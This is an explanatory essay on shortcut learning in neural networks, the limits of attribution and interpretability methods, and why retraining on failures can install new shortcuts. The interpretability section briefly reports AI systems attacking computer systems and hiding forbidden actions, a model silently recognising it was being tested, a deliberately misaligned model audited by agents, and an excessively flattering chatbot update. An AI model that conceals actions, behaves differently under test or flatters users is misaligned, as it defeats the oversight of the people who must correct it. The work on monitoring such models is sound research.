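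Recognising which hospital a scan came from can help a classifier predict pneumonia, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of scans, and 30% of the patients at one have pneumonia but only 2% at the other. A classifier that identifies the hospital from a token on the scan and ignores the lungs will rank a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above a randomly chosen scan without it 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. At a third hospital, where every scan carries the same token, this classifier would do no better than guessing.

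D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons a network may learn a shortcut. One is that the shortcut improves the test score. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical markings doctors had drawn in ink around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph didn't show, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored lower. Retraining such a network with another seed should produce the same fault.

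In other cases, a rule without the shortcut would score just as well, but the network happens to learn a different rule. The fault then varies between copies of the network. The researchers showed this with BERT, a language model, which they trained from scratch five times and then tuned 20 times from each result. One task was to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. To measure reliance on gender stereotypes, the researchers paired "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" with the same sentence about a doctor or another profession, and compared the model's similarity ratings for the two pairs. They then checked how closely these ratings followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies, although all the copies did about equally well on the ordinary test.

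The radar model is like BERT in this respect, because the three features are equally good evidence in its training data. If one training aircraft in fifty were instead a slow propeller plane with an otherwise typical echo, speed would be slightly worse evidence than strength or steadiness. Training would then tend to favour the rule that fails on geese, regardless of the starting weights.

### Texture and shape

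The best-studied shortcut in image recognition is surface texture. In late 2018, two groups challenged the assumption, then held by many researchers, that convolutional networks recognise objects roughly as people were thought to, by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled the outlines of objects with the textures of other objects. The outline had some influence on how a network classified man-made things, but little or none on how it classified animals. The network also failed to recognise glass figurines and line drawings.

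Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared how people and four networks classified the same 1,280 pictures. Each picture resembled a natural image but had conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. The researchers were wary of relying on drawings and silhouettes, which a network might misclassify just because they look so unlike its training photographs. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the person then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers didn't mention shape or texture in the instructions, and they told people that no answer was right or wrong.

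When people's answers matched one of the two cues, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue. There were many of those because a substantial share of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

Texture is enough to classify much of ImageNet. The researchers tested a modified network that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape. Its five best guesses still included the right category for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which preserved the shapes but made texture useless as a cue. The patch network scored only 10.0% when trained and tested on these pictures.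 ResNet-50 trained on them went by shape 81% of the time when shape and texture conflicted. Its design therefore allowed it to learn shape, but the original photographs could often be classified without it.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) questions this way of measuring the bias, because a score for shape relative to texture does not measure how well a model handles either. A model might handle both well but classify by texture when the two conflict. The study tested 86 models on pairs of pictures that arrange the same local pieces into two different objects, so a model must use the arrangement to recognise both.

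*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes that many earlier tests concentrated on objects' outlines, although shading, shadows and internal edges also convey shape, especially from unusual angles. To study these cues separately, the researchers made 120,000 images of objects with substituted textures.

The newest networks still differ from people on silhouettes. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison of human volunteers with more than 200 networks of varied design and training. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report, describes how the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture such as fur, or filled the frame with many small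 copies of an object, which kept the details but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and people consistently did better than the networks on silhouettes alone. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a German newspaper report, mentions cats that were labelled "crossword puzzle".

The silhouette result has the weakness that Geirhos and colleagues tried to avoid in 2018. A solid black silhouette of a cat is unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, so a wrong answer could come from reliance on texture or from the unfamiliarity itself. The texture and small-copies pictures help separate these explanations, and the researchers attribute the failures to the networks' preference for local detail. Either way, the difference from human vision has lasted through eight years of new designs and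 larger training sets.

### Two accurate networks and one physical signal

People can see that an image of a cat with an elephant's skin is a trick, but scientific data are often harder to check because few people can tell by eye which marks in a measurement matter. When researchers send X-rays through a crystal, the rays scatter strongly at particular angles that depend on the spacing of the atoms. Researchers can work out the crystal's structure from the resulting peaks, called Bragg reflections.

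In a study published in October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University tested two neural networks on estimating the proportions of two crystal structures, alpha and beta, in a titanium alloy from X-ray measurements. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* reports that one network was first trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The other was trained on the same photographs and then on simulated X-ray measurements. The researchers then tuned both on the same 250 real measurements.

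Both networks were highly accurate in conventional tests. The researchers then tested how robust the networks' estimates were to changed conditions, and mapped which parts of the input each network relied on. The network trained without the simulated data used background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the Bragg reflections.

Unlike in the experiments with seeds, the researchers here deliberately gave one network more relevant experience. The simulated measurements contained the physics of the peaks but presumably not the accidental background of a particular laboratory's equipment, so they made the peaks the more useful cue before the network saw any real data. With only 250 real examples, this earlier training can easily determine which cue the network uses. The background must also have carried some information about the alloy, or the first network could not have scored well.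 For example, it might have reflected differences in how the laboratory prepared or measured the samples, and another laboratory's background might not follow the same pattern.

### The tank story and its reconstruction

Many introductions to shortcuts use the legend of an army network that was meant to recognize tanks but learned to recognize the weather instead. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the research that seems to have inspired the story could not have had this problem, because the researchers had constructed their training data correctly. The essay accepts that biased data are a real problem but argues that the story exaggerates it, and recommends teaching with real cases instead.

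The essay also gives an example of a newer legend starting to form. A 2017 article described a network that was supposed to distinguish wolves from dogs but had learned to look for snow. The article's source was a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, who had trained the bad classifier on purpose to see whether explaining its answers would help people notice the fault. The explanations helped almost all of their subjects do so.

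Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, later reproduced the failure described in the tank story. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests on dark days, and used them to tune CLIP, a model that had already learned from a large collection of pictures and captions. The resulting classifier separated a sample of 30 training pictures perfectly. The researchers then tested it on pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. In a sample of 30 of these, most of the 15 pictures it rated most likely to show tanks had no tank, because it had learned to use brightness.

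The reconstruction shows that a modern network can make the mistake in the story if its training data make it likely. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers chose the pictures to produce the fault. They were also promoting their own method for finding alternative rules that fit the same data, and they gave no accuracy figures. The chest X-rays and the titanium measurements are better evidence that shortcuts arise by accident.

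### Cues that people do not use

Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends partly on what people want the network to learn. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in their 2020 review that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". People expect a program to sort stars and moons by shape, but nothing in the training pictures specifies that it should. They also noted that copying human judgement is not always the goal, since in medicine we may want a system that does better than people.

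*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) extends this argument and argues that networks can find real evidence that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a trained network change its answer, for instance from dog to cat. They labelled each altered picture with the network's new answer and trained a second network on these pictures alone. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the second network classified unaltered pictures far better than chance. The faint patterns added to the dog pictures must therefore also occur in real pictures of cats.

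In chess, people could learn such evidence. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes work by Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, with AlphaZero, the company's chess program. Kim had grandmasters solve puzzles to learn concepts taken from the program. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped at least some of the concepts. If Kim had rejected every concept that experts didn't already use, she would have dismissed knowledge they turned out to want.

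Ilyas and colleagues tested their second network on pictures from the same kind of collection that supplied the patterns, so their evidence does not show that the patterns are useful elsewhere. A chess concept keeps working because the rules are the same in every game, but a pattern can be reliable in one collection of pictures and useless in another. For this reason, the review by Geirhos and colleagues counts patterns that are almost invisible to people as shortcuts. The two groups largely agree about what networks learn, but they differ on whether predicting well within one collection is enough to make a cue legitimate. That depends on where people will use the classifier. The hospital token, for example, was a real and predictive cue as long as the scans came from the same hospitals.

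The speed model has the same problem, even though it classifies the geese correctly. A slow-moving helicopter might have a strength of 0.9, a steadiness of 0.9 and a speed of 0.1. The speed model gives it only an 8% probability of being an aircraft, while the strength-and-steadiness model gives it 92%. An airport with many helicopters and few geese would be better off with the strength-and-steadiness model, even though that model mistakes the flock for an aircraft.

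## Why it is hard to say what caused a particular error

An engineer who asks why the network classified the flock as an aircraft might want to know which parts of the echo raised the score, how the network computed that score, or which training examples led it to compute the score that way. For the strength-and-steadiness model, all three answers are short. Strength and steadiness raised the score, the computation was 3s + 3t − 3, and every aircraft in the training data had a strong, steady echo. In a network with millions of weights, each question needs its own methods, and answering one does not answer the others.

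To repair the network, an engineer also needs an explanation that predicts which other inputs it will misclassify. "The echo was very strong" and "the model doesn't use speed" are both true in the case of the flock, but they lead to different predictions about the next flock.

### Scoring the parts of an input

An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributes to the output. The simplest method uses the gradient with respect to the input, which measures how fast the output would rise if one measurement increased slightly. In the strength-and-steadiness model, the gradient of the log-odds for any echo is 3 for strength, 3 for steadiness and 0 for speed.

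SHAP, a widely used alternative, starts from an average training echo, switches the measurements to the flock's values one at a time, and credits each measurement with the resulting change in output. In a complicated network, the credit can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all the orders. In the radar model, the order makes no difference, and each score is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the flock's value and the training average. If half of the training echoes are aircraft, the average is 0.5 for every feature, and an average echo has log-odds of zero.

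| Attribution | Strength | Steadiness | Speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, typical aircraft | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 |
| SHAP, flock of geese | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 5.7 |

Echo strength accounts for 79% of the flock's total, but capping extreme strengths would not correct the error. If an engineer capped every echo's strength at 0.9, the typical value for a training aircraft, the flock's log-odds would be 2.4, and the model would still classify it as an aircraft with 91.7% confidence. At a steadiness of 0.9, the model classifies a flock as an aircraft whenever its strength exceeds 0.1, the typical value for a single bird.

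The score of zero for speed is a better clue, but only to someone who already knows that geese fly more slowly than aircraft. Neither score explains why the model learned to treat strength as evidence of an aircraft.

The scores also depend on which of several equally good models the engineers happened to train. The speed model fits the same training data, but its ranking puts speed first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. In the radar example, a faithful ranking changes when training produces the other model, so it isn't stable. An engineer could keep the ranking stable by declaring strength and speed tied, but then it would be incomplete and describe neither model.

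### Saliency maps and random networks

For image classifiers, engineers often display attributions as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the highest scores. If the map for a photograph of a bird shows the bird's outline, that does not prove the network recognised the bird by its shape.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change.

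When the researchers randomised the network's layers, the maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps however many layers they randomised. Those maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

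Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the randomisation began, but the outline of the bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Because of the multiplication, the picture itself can dominate the map. The same thing can happen with the flock. If the radar model had equal, meaningless weights for all three features, multiplying each weight by its measurement would still rank strength highest, because 2.0 is the largest of the flock's measurements.

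In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy. These networks could only guess the labels of new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits, and the researchers warned that an analyst could also mistake some of the other maps for real explanations.

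*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, does respond to randomised weights. This shows that the methods' explanations depend on the network's weights, which is necessary but not sufficient for the explanations to be correct.

Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several kinds of analysis besides saliency maps can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run a very large number of statistical comparisons without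 correcting for chance. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives.

### What attributions predict about nearby inputs

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing at the basic task of predicting how the output responds when one feature changes slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for any method with two properties that seem to make its scores trustworthy. The first is that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline. The second is that when the output is a sum of separate contributions, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

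This can happen in a variation on the radar model. Suppose the contribution from strength rises as before up to a strength of 0.9, then falls by 0.5 for each further unit. The training data cannot rule this out because they contain no stronger echoes. Strength then contributes 2.15 to the flock's log-odds, compared with a training average of 1.5, so its SHAP score is +0.65. Strengthening the echo would lower the log-odds, although an engineer might infer from the positive score that a stronger echo would look even more like an aircraft.

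The score compares the flock with distant training examples, but the engineer wants to know how the network behaves on inputs close to the flock. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a flexible model can behave in any way near an input and still have any score there, depending on how it behaves elsewhere. Two networks can therefore have the same score for a feature but respond to it in opposite ways.

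The theorem concerns the worst case among all the networks a design allows, and ordinary training might avoid such networks. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tables of measurements and three image collections. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tested whether the attributions predicted the direction of the change and whether they identified the features with a large effect.

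SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other methods that use only the network's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because the networks trained on it were simpler. On images, every method performed about as well as random guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the network directly. They calculate that about 20,000 queries can show whether a network responds to small changes in any of ten pixels, with no false alarms and a more than 90% chance of detecting an effect. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For the flock, a few queries would be enough. An engineer who lowered the strength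 step by step would find that the answer stays "aircraft" down to 0.1, and so would not bother with the cap.

### Confident answers from a twentieth of the pixels

A correct attribution may also make no sense to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of pixels from which a network would still give the same answer. They repeatedly blanked out the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, networks were still at least 99% confident when, on average, fewer than 5% of the pixels remained.

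The researchers then kept the best 5% of pixels in every test picture and measured the accuracy of three networks.

| Network | Whole pictures | Best 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

Four people who saw only the best 5% of pixels from 100 pictures were right 19.2% of the time on average, while people recognise about 94% of the whole pictures. Carter and colleagues call the networks' behaviour overinterpretation, which means finding strong evidence for a category where a person can see nothing that belongs to it.

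A picture with 95% of its pixels missing is itself an unfamiliar input, so the networks' confidence might only be another case of the errors described earlier. To test this, the researchers trained new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks classified the selected pixels of new pictures with 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy, so the pixels carry information that generalises within CIFAR-10. However, some of that information may come from the selection. The first network's answer determined which pixels were kept, so their positions alone could reveal part of that answer.

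On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of a picture's pixels to classify it with 90% confidence. Many of those pixels lay near the border, away from the object. In a picture of a pizza, they showed mostly the plate and table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they showed sky.

The selected pixels also differed between networks. One copy of ResNet18 was 94.8% accurate on the pixels selected for it, but a second copy, trained on the same data from a different random start, was only 25.8% accurate on those pixels. An explanation of one copy's error may therefore not apply to a retrained copy. Averaging several networks helped somewhat, since the combined classifier needed more pixels to reach the same confidence.

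These results are a problem for anyone who chooses an attribution method by how sensible its output looks. If a network relies on scattered pixels that mean nothing to people, a faithful method should highlight those pixels. A method that highlights the pizza instead would be less accurate, even though its output would be more reassuring.

### The horse and the source tag

Attribution succeeds most clearly when the network relies on something a person can recognise. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined a classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. Attribution maps highlighted a corner of the photographs where many of the horse pictures had a line of text identifying their source. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed this text, and it labelled a picture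 of a car as a horse when they pasted the text onto it.

The classifier was an older design, not a deep network, but Carter and colleagues note that deep networks can also learn to use source tags. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it.

The map alone would have left the diagnosis in doubt. The diagnosis is convincing because the researchers found the tag in the training pictures and because it correctly predicted how the classifier would label new ones. It also suggests a repair, which is to remove the tags and retrain. For the flock, an equally good diagnosis would predict that the model will misclassify any slow echo that is steady enough, including a faint one.

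### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Attribution leaves out the steps between the input and the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a demanding standard for success, which is to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The paper divides the work into three stages: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions.

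Researchers have sometimes met this standard in small networks. One network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, from 12 back to 1. They found that it used Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, rather than carrying digits as a person might.

Larger networks are difficult even to split into parts. The obvious part is the neuron, which produces one number at each step, but a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

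The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many neurons. With two neurons and three concepts, the patterns could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. To measure how strongly a concept is present, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the concept's pattern and adds the results. If only the first concept is present, its sum is 1 and the other two sums are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero.

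The first neuron is part of all three patterns, so its activity alone does not show which concept is present. The arrangement also works only if concepts rarely occur together. If the first two concepts are present at once, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. An unfamiliar input that combines concepts in a new way could in principle cause this kind of interference.

### What sparse dictionaries recover

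Researchers use sparse dictionary learning to try to undo superposition. They record the activity in one layer of a network, then train a second, smaller network to reconstruct that activity accurately from a much longer list of features, using only a few at a time. They then look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to describe what those inputs have in common. Many of the features appear to match recognisable concepts.

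Sharkey and colleagues list several problems with this method, and some of them bear directly on explaining errors:

- **The reconstruction loses too much.** When researchers replaced activity inside the language model GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features, its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An error might depend on the part that the dictionary leaves out.
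- **A feature can have hidden exceptions.** One that seems to detect words beginning with "e" may stay inactive for "elephant", because a separate elephant feature has taken over that word. Its description then gives wrong predictions for exactly the inputs that nobody checked.
- **The features depend on the data used to find them.** Dictionaries built from general text lacked good features for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while dictionaries built from chat conversations had them. A dictionary built from the echoes of aircraft and single birds would have little reason to include a feature for flocks.
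- **The dictionary describes activity, not mechanisms.** It can show that a feature was active when the network made an error, but researchers need further work to find out how the weights produced that activity and what effect it had.

Some researchers now doubt that networks are as tangled as this approach assumes. In late 2026, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, published two studies that again examined single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier behind much of the early evidence, resulted mostly from design faults and weak interpretability tools. In a version with design changes that are now standard, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

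In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the cases examined had one main job and that only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The 90% and 1.7% figures come from different models and methods, and Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job. In Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they will be active.

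Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the company has a commercial interest in it being right. In a forum reply in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous commenter testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but recalls that one original purpose of the field was to anticipate problems before they appeared in use. Researchers write and check descriptions of neurons using inputs they have already collected. If every available example that activates a neuron shows aircraft, "detects aircraft" is an accurate description until a flock of birds activates the neuron too.

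### From complete explanations to diagnosis

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team used to aim for a full understanding of networks' mechanisms but now favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months.

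It is hard to say what caused a particular error partly because a complete account has been difficult to achieve. Lindsey also says partial answers are urgently needed. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident. Recent models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so investigators learn less from reading their output about how they reached a decision.

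One newer tool translates a language model's internal activity into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information about the activity the description must contain. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

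They used the tool to examine Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and it helped them diagnose several worrying behaviours. In some cases, the model's internal activity suggested that it recognised a test, but its output did not mention this. In a separate exercise, AI agents with the tool were better at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could do so without seeing its training data. Lindsey reports that such tools now support monitoring at Anthropic but are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

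Finding the cause of an error does not by itself remove it. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire hopes to do both by tracing a fault to its root and making a precise edit to the network. Its main example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot excessively flattering. Expert testers had noticed before release that something felt "off", and Goodfire argues that better tools might have helped OpenAI diagnose the problem. The company is optimistic partly because researchers can measure every weight in a network and repeat any experiment on it, which biologists cannot do with a living brain. It also concedes that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a network's behaviour people will be able to explain.

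### Tracing an error to the training data

Even a complete description of the network's computation would not identify the examples that produced it. The direct way to measure one example's effect is to remove it, train the network again and compare the answers. With a million examples, this would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained network. If an example gets a little extra weight ε in the training loss, the estimate is:

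change in the network's weights ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on that example)

H is a table of how each weight's gradient changes when any weight changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Removing the example corresponds to a small negative ε. Engineers can then use the estimated change in the weights to work out how the answer for the flock would change.

Sharkey and colleagues mention influence functions as a common technique from when researchers mostly studied small and medium-sized models. The method is hard to apply accurately to deep networks. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so engineers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but engineers often stop earlier. It is accurate only for small changes to the training data, and removing a whole group of examples may not be a small change.

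The estimates are also hard to check because a new random seed alone can change many of a network's answers, as D'Amour and colleagues found. If engineers remove one example, retrain with a new seed and get a different answer, the new seed may have caused the change.

The two radar models show a more basic limit. They were trained on the same echoes, and in both runs training added 2 to each of the three weights, which raised the flock's log-odds by 2 × (2.0 + 0.9 + 0.15) = 6.1. In one run the log-odds went from −0.4 to 5.7, and the model classified the flock as an aircraft. In the other they went from −8.2 to −2.1, and the model classified it as a bird. Each training echo had the same effect on the flock's score in both runs. The models gave different answers only because their starting weights differed, so no list of influential examples could explain why one was wrong and the other right.

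The formula also can't be used directly on this data. If the weight for strength rises and the weight for speed falls by the same amount, the loss on the training echoes does not change, so H has no inverse and engineers have to add a small constant to it first. Large networks usually have many combinations of weight changes that barely affect the training loss. In the radar model, the constant matters most when engineers want to predict how the flock's score would change if they added the flock to the training data with the label "bird". When the constant is small, halving it nearly doubles the predicted change, so the engineers would learn more by retraining the model and testing it.

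## What retraining on the failures changes and what it leaves

Suppose the engineers retrain the network before they fully understand the error. They label the flock "bird", add it to the training examples and run gradient descent again. This lowers the loss on the flock through whichever weight changes raise the loss on the other examples least. Those changes may have nothing to do with how geese differ from aircraft.

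### A patch for the radar model

In the strength-and-steadiness model, the flock's gradient lowers the weight for echo strength the most, because strength is the flock's largest measurement. But typical aircraft depend on that weight too, so their scores fall with it, and their gradients push it back up.

A real network also has many weights that the old examples barely use. We can give the radar model one by adding a ReLU that computes max(0, *s* − 1.2), with an output weight that starts at zero. The ReLU outputs zero for every echo weaker than 1.2, including all the original training examples, so changing its output weight doesn't affect their loss. For the flock, it outputs 0.8.

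Suppose retraining leaves the old weights alone and moves the new one to −12. This number is invented, like the rest of the model:

log-odds of aircraft = 3s + 3t − 3 − 12 × max(0, s − 1.2)

The flock's log-odds fall from 5.7 to −3.9, and the model now classifies it as a bird. The table also includes two echoes that were not in the training data, one from a flock of starlings and one from a large airliner.

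| Echo | *s* | *t* | Probability of aircraft before | Probability of aircraft after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single bird | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Typical aircraft | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Flock of geese | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.997 | 0.02 |
| Flock of starlings | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Large airliner | 2.1 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.01 |

The patched model no longer makes the reported error. It still classifies the starlings as an aircraft because their echo is too weak to activate the new ReLU. It used to classify the airliner correctly but now classifies it as a bird, which is probably a worse mistake at an airport than the original one. At a steadiness of 0.9, the model classifies any echo with a strength between 0.1 and about 1.57 as an aircraft and any stronger echo as a bird, regardless of speed.

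The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The patched model gets the same score as before on the old test set, and it correctly classifies new flocks that resemble the first one. It also fits the enlarged training data slightly better than the speed model does. Both have the same loss on typical echoes, but the loss on the flock is 0.02 for the patched model and 0.12 for the speed model, which assigns a lower probability to the flock being a bird.

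### Repairs that cover only the examples supplied

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tested whether retraining on failures prevents new ones. They used a program that altered images at random and kept any change that raised a network's confidence in some category. It produced images that people could not recognise but that the network classified with near certainty. They put these images in a new category, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and ran the program again to look for images that would fool the new network.

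Retraining did not help on handwritten digits. The researchers started with 6,000 fooling images, about as many as the training set had of each digit, and added 1,000 in each later round. After 15 rounds, a quarter of the training images were fooling images, and the evolutionary algorithm could still produce new ones that fooled the network.

On ImageNet, by contrast, one round of retraining reduced the median confidence that evolution could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retraining took 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary category contains. The researchers suspect that the evolved images, which tend to have symmetrical or repeated patterns, are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

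The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 other images in the category for fooling images. These were made with the same kind of program, but people had chosen them because they looked like something recognisable. The network had learned to recognise the program's style, which explains why new fooling images were harder to make. But the style is not what made the labels on the original images wrong, so retraining seems to have taught the network a shortcut.

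Evolutionary search targets a network's weak points, unlike ordinary unfamiliar inputs such as a flock of geese. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found a similar limit without such a search in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs in 16 categories, using a different distortion of the photographs for each copy. Two of the distortions look much alike to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

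Where human scores were available, each network did far better than people on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on one of the two kinds of noise was close to chance on the other. Training on one distortion slightly improved accuracy on a few others and reduced it on some.

Training on a wider range of distortions did not solve this. The researchers trained two more networks on everything except one kind of noise. Both did well on all eight image types they were trained on, but they classified only about 11% to 14% of pictures correctly when the pictures contained the unseen noise. Guessing would get about 6% right, and a network trained on that noise got over 70%.

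These networks learned from only about a fifth of ImageNet, so the result does not establish a fixed limit. In D'Amour and colleagues' later experiments, the network trained on many more pictures handled pixelated ones far better than ResNet-50 did. Broader training can help with distortions nobody listed in advance, but it is a different remedy from adding the failures to the training data.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

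A repair can also fix the problem it targets but make the network rely more on a different cue. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars picture set to study this. The task is to tell "urban" cars such as sedans from "country" ones such as trucks. They pasted each car onto a street or a rural scene and put a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time.

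An ordinarily trained network was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the same mix. The researchers then tried several ways to make it ignore one or both shortcuts. The simplest was to resample the training pictures so that the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The table shows accuracy on unusual pictures minus accuracy on the usual mix.

| Training | Accuracy on the usual mix | Unusual background only | Unusual object only | Both unusual |
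|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 points | −11.2 points | −69.2 points |
| Resampled by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Resampled by object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Resampled by both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Resampling by background removed the background problem but tripled the drop in accuracy for an unusual object. Resampling by object had the opposite effect. When the researchers resampled by both, the network relied little on either shortcut but was much less accurate overall, presumably because so few training pictures remained. Only one in 400 had both an unusual background and an unusual object.

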